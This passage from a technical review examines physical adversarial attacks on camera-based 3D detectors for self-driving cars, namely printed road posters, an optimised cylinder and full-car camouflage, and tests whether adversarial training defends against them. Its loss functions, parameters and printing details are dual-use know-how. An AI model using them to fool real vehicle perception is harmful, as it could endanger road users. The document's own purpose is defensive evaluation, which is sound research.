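They also printed an AdvRoad poster on banner fabric and tested it against a detector trained for their own camera. The poster caused the detector to report a false vehicle in 49.4 per cent of 344 trials in sunlight, 28.3 per cent of 276 in shade and 19.5 per cent of 292 indoors. Wrinkles and partial covering weakened the attack less than poor light did, which fits the researchers' view that the road-like patterns depend on accurate colour. They do not mention hardening this detector.

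Li and colleagues hope that future research will bring the search back into the training of camera detectors. Results from 2D detection suggest that this may not be enough. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternates between optimising new patches against YOLOv10, a 2D detector, and hardening the detector against them. Patches from later rounds generalised better to other detectors than earlier ones did, and adversarial training alone did not harden the detector sufficiently against them.

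## Training on pixel noise and testing with a 3D object

Adv3D trained detectors on pictures of an adversarial car, and AdvRoad trained them on posters. Pixel noise would be more convenient, because it needs no renderer and the defender does not have to guess what an attacker will build. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on pixel noise protects a camera detector against a solid object. They fine-tuned BEVDet on noisy images and then placed a patterned cylinder beside the cars in the test scenes. The pattern still hid more than a third of the vehicles that the fine-tuned detector found when the cylinder was plain grey.

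### How projected gradient descent makes the noise

The noisy images come from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to search for the most harmful noise within a fixed limit. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, write one step of the search as

$$r_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(r_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L)\big)$$

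where $r_i$ is the noise after $i$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to the image, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any colour value. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every colour value moves up or down by $\alpha$. The projection then cuts any change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$.

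Li and colleagues used 20 steps of 1/255 each and limited the total change to any colour value to 8/255. Colour values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255, so each step changes a value by one level. A value of 120 can reach 128 after eight upward steps, and the projection cancels any further rise.

They replaced 10 per cent of BEVDet's training data with PGD images and fine-tuned the detector for two epochs. The nuScenes training set has 28,130 keyframes of six pictures each, so about 2,800 keyframes contained noise. The description suggests that they generated this noise once, before fine-tuning. If so, the method is adversarial augmentation, although they call it adversarial training.

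### The cylinder beside the car

The test object starts as a grey cylinder, 2 m high and 60 cm across, standing 10 cm from the right rear corner of a car. The optimiser changes the cylinder's colours and can move each point of its surface by up to 10 cm. An attacker would not need access to the target car, unlike with the full-body camouflage in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*.

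The search is for a single cylinder that works in every scene. The cylinder should lower the detector's confidence at the car's position, push the predicted box away from the true one, and make the bird's-eye-view feature map as different as possible from that of the original scene. The third goal is meant to produce false detections elsewhere, but removing it only raised mAP under attack from 0.130 to 0.131.

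The cylinder's colours affect detection far more than its shape does. In tests that ignored objects standing in front of the cylinder, optimising only the colours lowered BEVDet's mAP from 0.263 to 0.136, while optimising only the shape lowered it to 0.252.

The renderer uses each camera's position and lens parameters to draw the same cylinder in every image where it should appear. To find what stands in front of the cylinder, the program first looks for labelled objects whose boxes in the image overlap the cylinder's. It then checks on a map from above whether each of these objects stands within the wedge of ground between the camera and the cylinder. If one does, a segmentation network traces its outline, and the program removes that area from the rendered cylinder. Adv3D's pasted car had no such correction. However, the check covers only labelled objects, so a wall or a tree would not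 hide the cylinder.

### Separating the pattern from the obstruction

A two-metre cylinder next to a car can hide part of the car whatever the cylinder's colour, so Li and colleagues also tested the plain grey cylinder. With the obstruction check switched on, BEVDet's mAP was 0.309 in clean scenes, 0.275 with grey cylinders and 0.160 with adversarial ones. The grey cylinder accounts for 22 per cent of the total loss, and the optimised pattern and shape account for the rest.

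The study's attack success rate also uses the grey cylinder as its baseline. It compares the number of vehicles detected beside adversarial cylinders with the number detected beside grey ones, so it leaves out most of the effect of obstruction. At an IoU threshold of 0.3, the rate for BEVDet was 45.4 per cent.

These figures come from crowded scenes. For BEVDet, Li and colleagues optimised the pattern with four cylinders per image but tested it with 15. In a separate test with cylinders at random visible positions, one cylinder lowered mAP from 0.300 to 0.243, and ten lowered it from 0.215 to 0.034. The success rate also rose with distance, from 36.6 per cent for vehicles within 20 m of the self-driving car to 92.9 per cent for those between 40 and 60 m away. One cylinder by the roadside would therefore do less harm than the main results suggest, especially to the detection of nearby cars.

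The study's first version, *The Meeseeks Mesh* (2025), has nearly the same results for BEVDet. For BEVDet4D, the success rate without the obstruction check rose from 32.1 per cent in that version to 53.0 per cent in the revised one, although mAP under attack stayed at 0.156. The revision does not explain the change, but the change does not affect the defence test, which used only BEVDet.

### What the hardened detector gained

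The table compares the two versions of BEVDet with the obstruction check switched on.

| Test scenes | mAP: ordinary | mAP: hardened | NDS: ordinary | NDS: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.394 | 0.378 |
| With grey cylinders | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.368 | 0.352 |
| With adversarial cylinders | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.267 | 0.279 |

Replacing the grey cylinders with adversarial ones cut the ordinary detector's mAP by 42 per cent and the hardened detector's by 30 per cent. With hardening, the attack's success rate fell from 45.4 to 34.6 per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.3, and from 51.5 to 38.0 per cent at 0.5. Training on noise therefore seems to have helped somewhat, but with a poor trade-off. It raised mAP by 0.017 in scenes with adversarial cylinders and lowered it by 0.025 in clean scenes, which are nearly all the scenes the detector would encounter.

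Li and colleagues optimised the cylinder's pattern on the standard BEVDet and reused it on the hardened one, so the attack was not adaptive. The small gain may therefore come from the pattern fitting the new weights less well, rather than from greater robustness.

The transfer tests indicate how large this effect could be. Without the obstruction check, the ordinary BEVDet lost 51 per cent of its mAP to the cylinder optimised on it, 46 per cent to one optimised on BEVDet4D and 29 per cent to one optimised on BEVFormer. Under the same conditions, the hardened BEVDet lost 38 per cent to the cylinder optimised on the ordinary version. A mismatch between cylinder and detector can evidently produce a difference of this size, but the mismatch should be smaller here because two epochs of fine-tuning leave a network much closer to the original than BEVFormer is.

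Fine-tuning another copy of BEVDet on clean images for two epochs would show how much of the gain, and of the loss on clean scenes, comes from the extra training. Optimising a new cylinder against the hardened detector would test it against an adaptive attack. The original search for BEVDet took 14.1 hours on eight GPUs, so repeating it would have been feasible.

Li and colleagues conclude that their attack can bypass "simple defense measures". Their results support this, and an adaptive attack would probably do more damage. The results are weaker evidence about noise training in general, because they do not show how the hardened BEVDet performs under PGD noise. If it resists the noise but not the cylinder, protection against the noise does not carry over to the cylinder. If it fails against both, two epochs with 10 per cent noisy data may have been too little training.

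### Why noise is a poor substitute for an object

There is still good reason to expect noise training to transfer badly, because in Mądry and colleagues' formula, training covers only changes within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Here that set contains changes of at most eight levels per colour value, spread over the whole image. A cylinder leaves most of the image unchanged but changes one region by far more than eight levels.

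If the camera has a focal length of 550 pixels at BEVDet's input size of 704 × 256, a cylinder 15 m away covers about 22 × 73 pixels, or 0.9 per cent of the image. Where an orange patch on the cylinder replaces grey road, the red value might rise by 100 levels, from 110 to 210, which is more than twelve times the PGD limit of eight. The squared changes in one colour channel add up to about 16 million for a cylinder that differs this much everywhere, and 11.5 million for noise that changes every pixel by the full eight levels. The totals are similar, but the cylinder's change is concentrated in a small area while the noise is spread across the whole image. A detector can learn to ignore faint noise across an image and still react strongly to a bold pattern in one place.

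The pattern may also resemble real objects. Li and colleagues describe pedestrian-like textures on the cylinder made for BEVFormer, and a cube optimised against BEVDet developed edges that look like traffic cones. They suggest that the detectors rely too much on which objects usually appear together. If this is right, learning to ignore faint noise would not help much, since a detector has to keep reacting to pedestrians and cones. But they based this explanation on how the textures look and did not test it separately.

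Results from undefended detectors also suggest that resistance to noise and resistance to local patterns are different properties. Xie and colleagues attacked several camera detectors with PGD noise and with patches placed over the objects. In attacks meant to cause misclassification, FCOS3D had an average mAP of 0.086 under noise, compared with 0.041 for a version of BEVDet. Under patches the order reversed, with 0.054 for FCOS3D and 0.063 for BEVDet. These are averages over several attack strengths on a small subset of nuScenes, so the reversal is only suggestive.

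### The printed cylinder

Li and colleagues also built their object. To make this easier, they kept the cylinder's shape fixed and optimised only its colours. After the usual ten epochs, they ran five more with simulated lighting for clear, rainy and night scenes and a penalty on sharp colour differences between neighbouring pixels. In simulation, without the obstruction check, the printable version lowered BEVDet's mAP to 0.137, close to the 0.130 reached by the unrestricted version.

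BEVDet expects pictures from six cameras around a vehicle, but Li and colleagues had only one camera. They put it on a tripod and moved it through six positions at the corners of a hexagon marked on the ground, turning the view by 60 degrees each time. They also took six extra photographs from slightly shifted viewpoints to help reconstruct the camera positions. Because they took the pictures one after another, this method suits parked cars and still scenes but can't show how detection changes as a vehicle drives past.

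As a control, the grey cylinder was photographed in the same place near a car as the printed adversarial one. BEVDet worked correctly with the grey cylinder. With the adversarial one, it shifted the car's bounding box, sometimes missed the car entirely, or reported a second car that was not there. In one scene it detected the cylinder as two pedestrians. Errors could also appear in the image from a camera that did not see the cylinder, and turning the cylinder could change the type of error.

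All of these results are qualitative. The example scenes show that the printed object can work, but Li and colleagues do not report the number of trials or a success rate, so it is unclear how often it does.

They acknowledge that the printed cylinder was less effective than the simulated one and attribute this mainly to its colours. Their optimiser defined colours as mixtures of red, green and blue light, but a printer uses cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink, which cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. They propose modelling the local printer's colour errors during optimisation, or replacing the print with a cylindrical electronic display. The explanation is plausible, particularly since the attack depends mostly on colour. But they did not test it by correcting the colours and repeating the trial, and differences in lighting or camera calibration could also have contributed.

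The colour gap also matters to a defender, because training a detector on rendered objects in screen colours may leave out the duller colours a printer produces. The defender could print a colour chart, photograph it, and apply the measured shifts to the training objects.

Li and colleagues tested the defence only in simulation. Their physical trial covered only undefended detection, and they do not report running the hardened BEVDet on the photographs. Doing so would have taken little extra work, although a fair comparison would also require counting the failures of both the hardened and undefended versions.

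### Other noise-trained camera detectors

No other study appears to have trained a camera-based 3D detector on pixel noise and then tested it against a patch or an object. The closest is *AdvMono3D* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which hardens detectors that work from a single image. It generates its training noise with a variant of PGD that increases the errors in the 2D box, the 3D box and the estimated depth in turn.

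For GUPNet, one of these detectors, AP for moderately difficult KITTI cars fell from 16.4 on clean images to 2.2 under ordinary PGD and 1.0 under the new attack. After adversarial training, it scored 13.6 on clean images, 8.2 under PGD and 4.9 under the new attack. Training on noise can thus give substantial protection against noise, but it noticeably lowers accuracy on clean images. The tests included only noise, so they do not show whether such a detector would withstand the cylinder better than the lightly fine-tuned BEVDet did.

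The defence in *AdvMono3D* adds a denoising network that switches on at random, which raised the three scores to 14.9, 9.3 and 8.0. The random switching is meant to make the detector unpredictable, but an attacker could average over the on and off settings, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over poses.

*RESBev* (2026), a newer method for making bird's-eye-view perception more robust, also applies all its adversarial attacks directly to the camera images. Its PGD noise changes colour values by at most four levels, half the limit in SABER.

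The choice of detector may matter too, because Li and colleagues hardened only BEVDet, and a more robust architecture might respond differently to noise training. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues optimised colour shifts, motion blur and geometric distortions of whole images against ten detectors. BEVDet had previously seemed resilient to random image corruptions, but these optimised changes reduced its precision to zero. PolarFormer held up best. The weakness is not confined to BEVDet, however. In SABER, the ordinary versions of BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer lost between 36 and 42 per cent of their mAP when cylinders optimised against them replaced the grey ones.

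## Fine-tuning camera detectors on a camouflaged car

Training on pixel noise gave BEVDet little protection against a solid object. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues instead trained on the attack itself, fine-tuning eight camera models on simulated images of a car covered in BEVCA, a camouflage they had optimised. One detector then found the camouflaged car almost as reliably as it had found the car in normal paint, but two others recovered less than half of the performance they had lost to the camouflage. All the tests used the pattern from the training images, and part of the improvement may come from training on more simulated images, not from the camouflage in them.

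### How the camouflage works

The car is an Audi E-Tron in the CARLA simulator. Lyu and colleagues collected 2,500 samples with views from six cameras on the self-driving car, and recorded the same scenes without the Audi. At each step of the search, a renderer applies the current pattern to the car in every view, and a second network adds the scene's light and shadows. That network comes from *CNCA* (2024), an earlier camouflage by the same group.

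Earlier attacks mostly lower the confidence of the detector's boxes. BEVCA instead tries to erase the car from the bird's-eye-view feature map. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big|B_{\text{adv},i}-B_{\text{no},i}\big|$$

where $B_{\text{adv}}$ is the map with the camouflaged car, $B_{\text{no}}$ is the map of the same scene without the car, and $M$ is the set of map entries around the car's position at which the two maps differ. If the loss came close to zero, this part of the map would be nearly the same as for an empty road, and any network that relied on the map would miss the car. An additional term favours smooth patterns.

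The choice of $M$ greatly affects how well the camouflage works. Measured from the self-driving car, $M$ covers the ground within 15 m of the camouflaged car's distance and within 15 degrees of its direction. For a car 20 m away, this region extends from 5 to 35 m and has an area of about 314 m², or 3 per cent of BEVFormer's map. When Lyu and colleagues used the whole map instead, the resulting camouflage barely lowered BEVFormer-base's AP, from 0.618 on normal paint to 0.612. Restricting the loss to the region around the car brought AP down to 0.191. A pattern optimised to lower the detector's confidence scores brought it down only to 0.564.

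Lyu and colleagues optimised the camouflage on BEVFormer-base alone, but it also harmed the performance of four other versions of BEVFormer and three segmentation networks, which mark the parts of the map that contain vehicles. Its effect depends on the car's position. Across 24 positions, each tested in 40 scenes, the AP of BEVFormer-base ranged from 0.001 to 0.641. The highest AP, for a car 15 m away at 180 degrees, is above the average for normal paint, so the camouflage probably did little harm there.

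### Eight models and one pattern

The models had been trained on real photographs from nuScenes and did badly on CARLA's simulated images. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model for one epoch on 500 ordinary CARLA samples before testing the attack. This raised BEVFormer-base's AP on the normally painted Audi from 0.309 to 0.618.

For the defence, they made another 500 samples showing the Audi with the BEVCA camouflage, using different camera configurations from those in the test set. They fine-tuned each of the eight models on these samples but do not report the number of epochs or the learning rate.

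The table gives AP for the five detectors and the IoU of the vehicle area for the three segmentation networks. The last column gives the gain from fine-tuning as a percentage of the loss from the attack. For BEVFormer-base, this is (0.615 − 0.191) / (0.618 − 0.191), or 99 per cent.

| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after fine-tuning | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
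| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 | 84% |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 | 88% |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 | 141% |
| Cross View Transformer | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 | 86% |
| SinBEVT | 0.570 | 0.273 | 0.549 | 93% |

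All eight models improved, although the pattern was optimised only on BEVFormer-base. A defender can evidently optimise a camouflage on one detector, which took about 20 hours on one GPU here, and use the same images to train others. But this shows only that eight networks can learn to recognise one pattern, not that training on it protects each network against attacks on its own weaknesses. A camouflage optimised on BEVFormer-small might still hide the car from the hardened BEVFormer-small, but nobody has tested this.

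The large differences in recovery are hard to explain. Network size alone does not explain them, because BEVFormer-small recovered 44 per cent and BEVFormer-small-seg-det 88 per cent. The "seg-det" versions have an extra output for segmentation, but when Li and colleagues introduced BEVFormer, adding this output raised its detection score on nuScenes (NDS) only from 0.517 to 0.520.

Uneven training may be part of the reason. BEVFormer-base is more accurate than BEVFormer-small on nuScenes but scores lower than it in CARLA on normal paint. One epoch on 500 samples may have adapted some models to the simulator better than others, and the same could have happened during the defence training. Each result also comes from a single run, and BEVFormer-tiny's gain of 0.035 is small enough that another run might not reproduce it.

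Fine-tuning worked much better than compression or blurring. Lyu and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring the camera images, and blurring the feature map on BEVFormer-base. Only the strongest blurring of the images helped, raising AP on the camouflaged car from 0.191 to 0.283. They write that severe compression slightly weakens the attack, but their figures show the opposite, with AP falling to 0.113 at the lowest JPEG quality.

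### How much of the gain comes from the simulator

Lift-Splat-Shoot scored 0.614 on the camouflaged car after fine-tuning, above the 0.509 it scored on the normally painted car before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had only removed the harm done by the camouflage, the score should have been about 0.509, so the network must have learned something else as well.

The detector may simply have become better at handling CARLA's images. The 500 ordinary samples had already raised its score on normal paint from 0.209 to 0.509, and more simulated data could have raised it further. *nuCarla* (2025), a CARLA dataset in the nuScenes format, suggests there was room for improvement. Four BEV detectors trained on it from scratch for 24 epochs all scored above 0.7 in both mAP and NDS, though on different scenes and averaged over six classes.

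Lyu and colleagues also attacked the models before adapting them to CARLA, so their results show how much ordinary simulated images help against the camouflage. The next table compares the gain on the camouflaged car from the 500 ordinary samples with the gain reported for the 500 camouflaged ones.

| Model | Gain from ordinary samples | Gain from camouflaged samples |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.111 | 0.424 |
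| BEVFormer-small | 0.159 | 0.194 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.223 | 0.035 |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 0.181 | 0.354 |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 0.160 | 0.268 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.130 | 0.361 |
| Cross View Transformer | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| SinBEVT | 0.167 | 0.276 |

Every model got better at finding the camouflaged car without having seen the camouflage in training. How to interpret the second column depends on which models the defence training started from. Lyu and colleagues write that they fine-tuned the "original" models, which could mean either the models trained only on nuScenes or the ones already adapted to CARLA.

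If the hardened versions started from the adapted models, they had seen 1,000 simulated samples and the undefended ones only 500. A fair control would be a model trained on another 500 samples in normal paint. Those samples would probably help less than the first 500, which adapted the model from photographs to simulated images. On that assumption, extra data explain at most 0.111 of BEVFormer-base's gain of 0.424, and the rest comes from training on the camouflage. Extra data could explain most of BEVFormer-small's gain and all of BEVFormer-tiny's.

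If the experiment used the models trained only on nuScenes, the undefended versions would serve as a control, because they and the hardened versions would have started from the same weights and seen the same number of simulated samples. Extra data could then explain the result for Lift-Splat-Shoot only if its hardened version trained for more than one epoch.

The detectors may also have learned to treat the camouflage itself as a sign of a car. A bold pattern that appears only on vehicles is easier to recognise than ordinary paint once a network has been trained on it. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) used this sensitivity to patterns to design objects that vision networks would recognise with more confidence.

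In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found a related effect in image classifiers, which they called label leaking. After training on noise from a simple one-step attack, their network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The attack used the correct label to compute the noise, and the network had learned to recognise the result. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their noise was less predictable. BEVCA's pattern doesn't depend on the label in this way, but it is the same on every car, so it is completely predictable.

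Two tests would help to separate these explanations. The first is to run the hardened Lift-Splat-Shoot on the normally painted Audi. If it also scored above 0.6 there, it would have improved on simulated images in general. If it scored much lower, it would be relying on the camouflage, and the defence might have made it worse at finding ordinary cars. The second is to put the pattern on a wall or a large box and check whether the network reports a vehicle there.

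Lyu and colleagues report no score on normal paint after the defence training, and none on real photographs. Tests on photographs matter because fine-tuning on CARLA's images could make a detector less accurate on the road. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) used a more informative design to study rendered training images. It compared separate copies of BEVFormer-small, each fine-tuned for four epochs with rendered images, ordinary image augmentation or no augmentation.

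### Would a different pattern still work?

The hardened models have not been tested on a new camouflage, and Adv3D's detector had almost no protection against a second car made in the same way. Lyu and colleagues could have tested their hardened detector without a new search, because they had already optimised other camouflages for the same Audi while comparing loss functions. One of these lowered the AP of BEVFormer-base to 0.392 and another to 0.471. They could also have started the BEVCA search from a different random pattern, or run it against the hardened detector as an adaptive attack. Either would have taken roughly another 20 hours of computing.

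Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, report a much smaller benefit from adversarial training. In simulation, it reduced the success rate of a car camouflage against Faster R-CNN, a 2D detector, only from 89.8 to 75.6 per cent. They do not describe the training examples. If these did not include the camouflage, the contrast with BEVFormer-base may show how much of BEVFormer-base's recovery depends on having seen the exact pattern.

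Clearer evidence comes from patches, which resemble a camouflage in that one pattern has to work in every image. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, tested an existing method that keeps adjusting a single patch while an image classifier trains. The classifier was right on 49 per cent of clean images, and on 41 per cent when the attacker optimised a new patch starting from random noise. Accuracy dropped to 9 per cent when the attacker changed only the starting point, using a piece of a real photograph instead of noise.

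Their own method keeps a large collection of patches. For each training image, it selects a stored patch, improves it with a few steps of an attack on the current network, and trains the network on the result. It then moves the stored patch $\Xi$ part of the way towards the improved patch $\xi$:

$$\Xi\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\xi$$

With $\sigma=0.25$, a stored colour value of 100 and an improved value of 140 give a new stored value of 110. The collection can therefore follow the network's changing weaknesses without a full search at every update. The method gives each patch its own incorrect target class and step size to keep the patches different.

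With 1,000 patches that started as pieces of photographs, the classifier was right on 59 per cent of clean images and at least 53 per cent of images under every attack tested. With the same number of patches started from random noise, its worst result was 23 per cent, so the variety of the starting patterns mattered a great deal.

Metzen and colleagues also hardened a 2D traffic-light detector. Its mAP under attack was 0.09 without a defence, 0.17 after training with one stored patch and 0.27 with ten. Using more attack steps per image and starting the patches from photographs raised it to 0.38, close to the clean score of 0.41. The older single-patch method reached 0.26, so the number of patches is not the only factor. These tests used digital patches on 2D networks. The equivalent for BEVFormer would be to train on a changing collection of whole-car patterns, running a few steps of the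 camouflage search between detector updates.

### The camouflage on a real Audi

Physical tests of vehicle camouflage often use scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, used 1:24 scale cars. Lyu and colleagues stuck their printed pattern onto a full-size Audi. They mounted six cameras on a platform at the positions and angles used in nuScenes, whereas Li and colleagues used only one camera for SABER's physical test. Lyu and colleagues took 150 samples each of the Audi in normal paint, with the CNCA pattern and with BEVCA, from various distances and angles.

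The table shows the percentage of vehicles that each detector found in normal paint but missed with the camouflage, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. None of the four detectors had any defence.

| Detector | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 30.0 | 49.6 |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5 | 47.0 |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0 | 42.1 |

BEVCA was made for BEVFormer-base but also worked on BEVDet without any access to it, and it hid the car from one version of BEVDet more often than from BEVFormer-base. The other version was trained with CBGS, which shows the network more examples of rare classes, and its failure rate was 22 points lower. Training choices not intended as a defence can apparently change a detector's vulnerability greatly.

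Some of the counted failures are probably misplaced boxes rather than undetected cars. For a car 4.9 m long, a box of the right size and heading but 1.7 m too far forward has an IoU of 0.48 and counts as a miss. Lyu and colleagues show examples in which the detector does not detect the car at all while finding other cars, scooters and pedestrians nearby, but they do not count these cases separately.

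CNCA did surprisingly well on the road for a pattern optimised against YOLOv3, a 2D detector. Its success rate against BEVFormer-base was 60 per cent of BEVCA's. In simulation, it had lowered the AP of the adapted BEVFormer-base by only 8 per cent, but that of the version trained only on nuScenes by 27 per cent. Lyu and colleagues do not specify which version they used on the road. If they used the nuScenes version, which would be the natural choice for real photographs, CNCA lost little of its effect outside the simulator, while BEVCA, which had lowered the same model's AP by 74 per cent in simulation, lost more. This comparison is rough because AP and success rate are different measures.

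The road trial did not include a random pattern, so it is unclear how often an unoptimised wrap would hide the car. Cars covered in bold patterns are rare in driving data, and their unfamiliar appearance alone may cause some misses. Differences in light or position between the three recordings could also contribute. All the samples show the same car. If each sample counts as an independent vehicle, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of at least eight points, larger than the difference between the two patterns on BEVDet-R50-CBGS.

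Lyu and colleagues do not report running any hardened model on these photographs. They had already fine-tuned BEVFormer-base and BEVFormer-small on the same camouflage and could have tested both without printing anything new. The 99 per cent recovery was therefore shown only in the simulator.

### From the rendered pattern to the printed one

Lyu and colleagues name lighting and deformation of the UV map as causes of the gap between results in simulation and on the road, but leave measuring their effects to future research. A UV map is a flat version of the pattern, with each point matched to a point on the car's surface. Curved bodywork does not flatten neatly, so the printed pattern may stretch or shrink when applied to the car.

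Liu and colleagues measured how much this can matter. Before optimising their camouflage, they adjusted the flat map outwards from the centre of each surface to minimise the stretching. They then printed patterns made with and without this correction, stuck them onto a 1:20 model car and filmed it on a turntable. With the original paint, Faster R-CNN detected the car in 81.8 per cent of frames, compared with 45.5 per cent with the uncorrected pattern and 9.1 per cent with the corrected one. The figures for YOLOv3 were 62.5, 79.5 and 1.1 per cent, so it detected the car more often with the uncorrected pattern than with the original paint.

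The scenery may also contribute. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, which used a 1:18 model car, attributes the loss of effectiveness mainly to CARLA's scenes, which did not closely match the places where the researchers took their photographs.

These differences could help or hurt a hardened detector. Stretching the camouflage weakens the attack, which makes the car easier to find, but a detector that has learned to recognise one exact pattern may not recognise a distorted copy. Fine-tuning on randomly stretched versions, with varied lighting and the duller colours that a printer produces, would prepare the detector for more of what its cameras will record.

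## Hardened models tested on printed attacks

None of the experiments described so far tested a hardened 3D detector on a printed or built object, and no other published study appears to have done so. SABER's printed cylinder and the full-size camouflaged Audi were tested on undefended detectors. The closest evidence comes from hardened networks that do easier tasks, such as estimating distances from a single image, finding people in photographs, or classifying faces and road signs. Researchers have tested the distance and person networks on footage of real printed patterns, but they only simulated the attacks on the classifiers.

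### A hardened network that estimates distance

In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) hardened two networks that estimate the distance of every pixel in a single image. These networks output no boxes, but a camera-based 3D detector also has to estimate distance from images. The attack is a pattern on the back of a car that makes the car seem farther away.

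Such networks can learn without measured distances, from pairs of photographs taken by two cameras 54 cm apart. The network estimates distances for one photograph, and the program uses them to work out where each point should appear in the other. It then copies the colours from those places to rebuild the first photograph. Wrong distances distort the rebuilt photograph, and training reduces this distortion.

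A point at distance $Z$ shifts by $fB/Z$ pixels between the two photographs, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. With a focal length of 600 pixels and cameras 0.54 m apart, a car 8 m away shifts by 600 × 0.54/8, or about 40 pixels. If a pattern makes the network place the car at 14 m, the program uses a shift of only 23 pixels and copies the wrong part of the picture.

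For adversarial training, Cheng and colleagues paste a flat photograph of a black SUV into both pictures, 5 to 10 m away and turned by up to 30 degrees. They add an adversarial pattern to the SUV in one picture and give that picture to the network, but use the clean pictures for the reconstruction and for measuring its error. The network can then reduce the error only by estimating the correct distance despite the pattern.

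The program computes new patterns as training proceeds. Each may change at most a tenth of the SUV's pixels, but by any amount, so it resembles a sticker more than faint noise. The search for a pattern $\delta$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha,R}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D_i(I')^2}\Big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}(\delta)$$

where $D_i(I')$ is the estimated distance of pixel $i$ in the attacked picture $I'$, and $n$ is the number of pixels. The average covers different distances $z$, angles $\alpha$ and backgrounds $R$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}$ penalises the number of changed pixels. The first term shrinks as the estimated distances grow.

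The table shows how far, in metres, each attack shifted the distances estimated by Monodepth2, one of the networks. Cheng and colleagues optimised the attacks against each version of the network, so the tests are adaptive.

| Attack on the car's picture | Original | Trained on sparse patterns | Trained on pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| A third of the pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 4.32 |
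| Pixel noise, up to a tenth of the colour range | 11.68 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| Patch over a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Training on sparse patterns hardly affected accuracy on ordinary scenes, where the mean error rose from 2.13 to 2.16 m.

Training with pixel noise protected this network against the patch as well as training with sparse patterns did, but it gave BEVDet little protection against SABER's cylinder. The noise used here was about three times as strong as SABER's, covered only the car, and came from a search that continued throughout training. SABER's weak result may therefore be partly due to its mild training, as well as to the difference between noise and objects.

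Errors of this size matter for 3D detection. A box misplaced by 6.08 m is outside all four nuScenes distance limits, the loosest of which is 4 m, while one misplaced by 0.25 m is within them all. The comparison is rough because a detector does not simply average the distances of a car's pixels.

### Other cars and a printed patch

An extended version of the study, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024), also tested objects not used in training. The researchers made new patterns for three other cars and a traffic barrier, again changing a tenth of the pixels. The table gives the average shift in estimated distance, in metres.

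| Object | Original network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Black SUV, used in training | 6.08 | 0.25 |
| Blue saloon | 4.26 | 0.65 |
| White saloon | 4.26 | 1.41 |
| Grey SUV | 6.38 | 1.57 |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 | 1.62 |

Hardening removed 96 per cent of the error for the SUV used in training and between 64 and 85 per cent for the other objects. The detector in Adv3D had almost no protection against a second car, but it was trained on one fixed texture, while the patterns used in training here kept changing. Even so, an error of 1.6 m would put a box outside the two strictest nuScenes distance limits.

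For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues attached a printed patch to the back of a real car and filmed it in traffic. They ran the original and the hardened Monodepth2 on the same scenes. The patch leaves a hole in the original network's depth map but not in the hardened network's.

The paper presents this result in pictures and a video, without measured errors, so it shows that the defence can work on a printed patch but not how often. The patch came from an earlier attack, and the paper does not describe making a new one against the hardened network. The test was also similar to the training, since both used a pattern on the nearly flat rear of a car. Camouflage covering a whole vehicle would be a harder test.

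### Training 2D detectors on patches and noise

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hardened 2D detectors and tested them on people in adversarial clothing, which the training had not included. They trained the detectors on ordinary photographs of 80 kinds of object. Each labelled object had a 50 per cent chance of receiving a patch. For each patch, the program placed a square at random inside the object's box, divided it into 64 smaller squares, and kept the half with the largest gradients, where a change affects the detector's error most.

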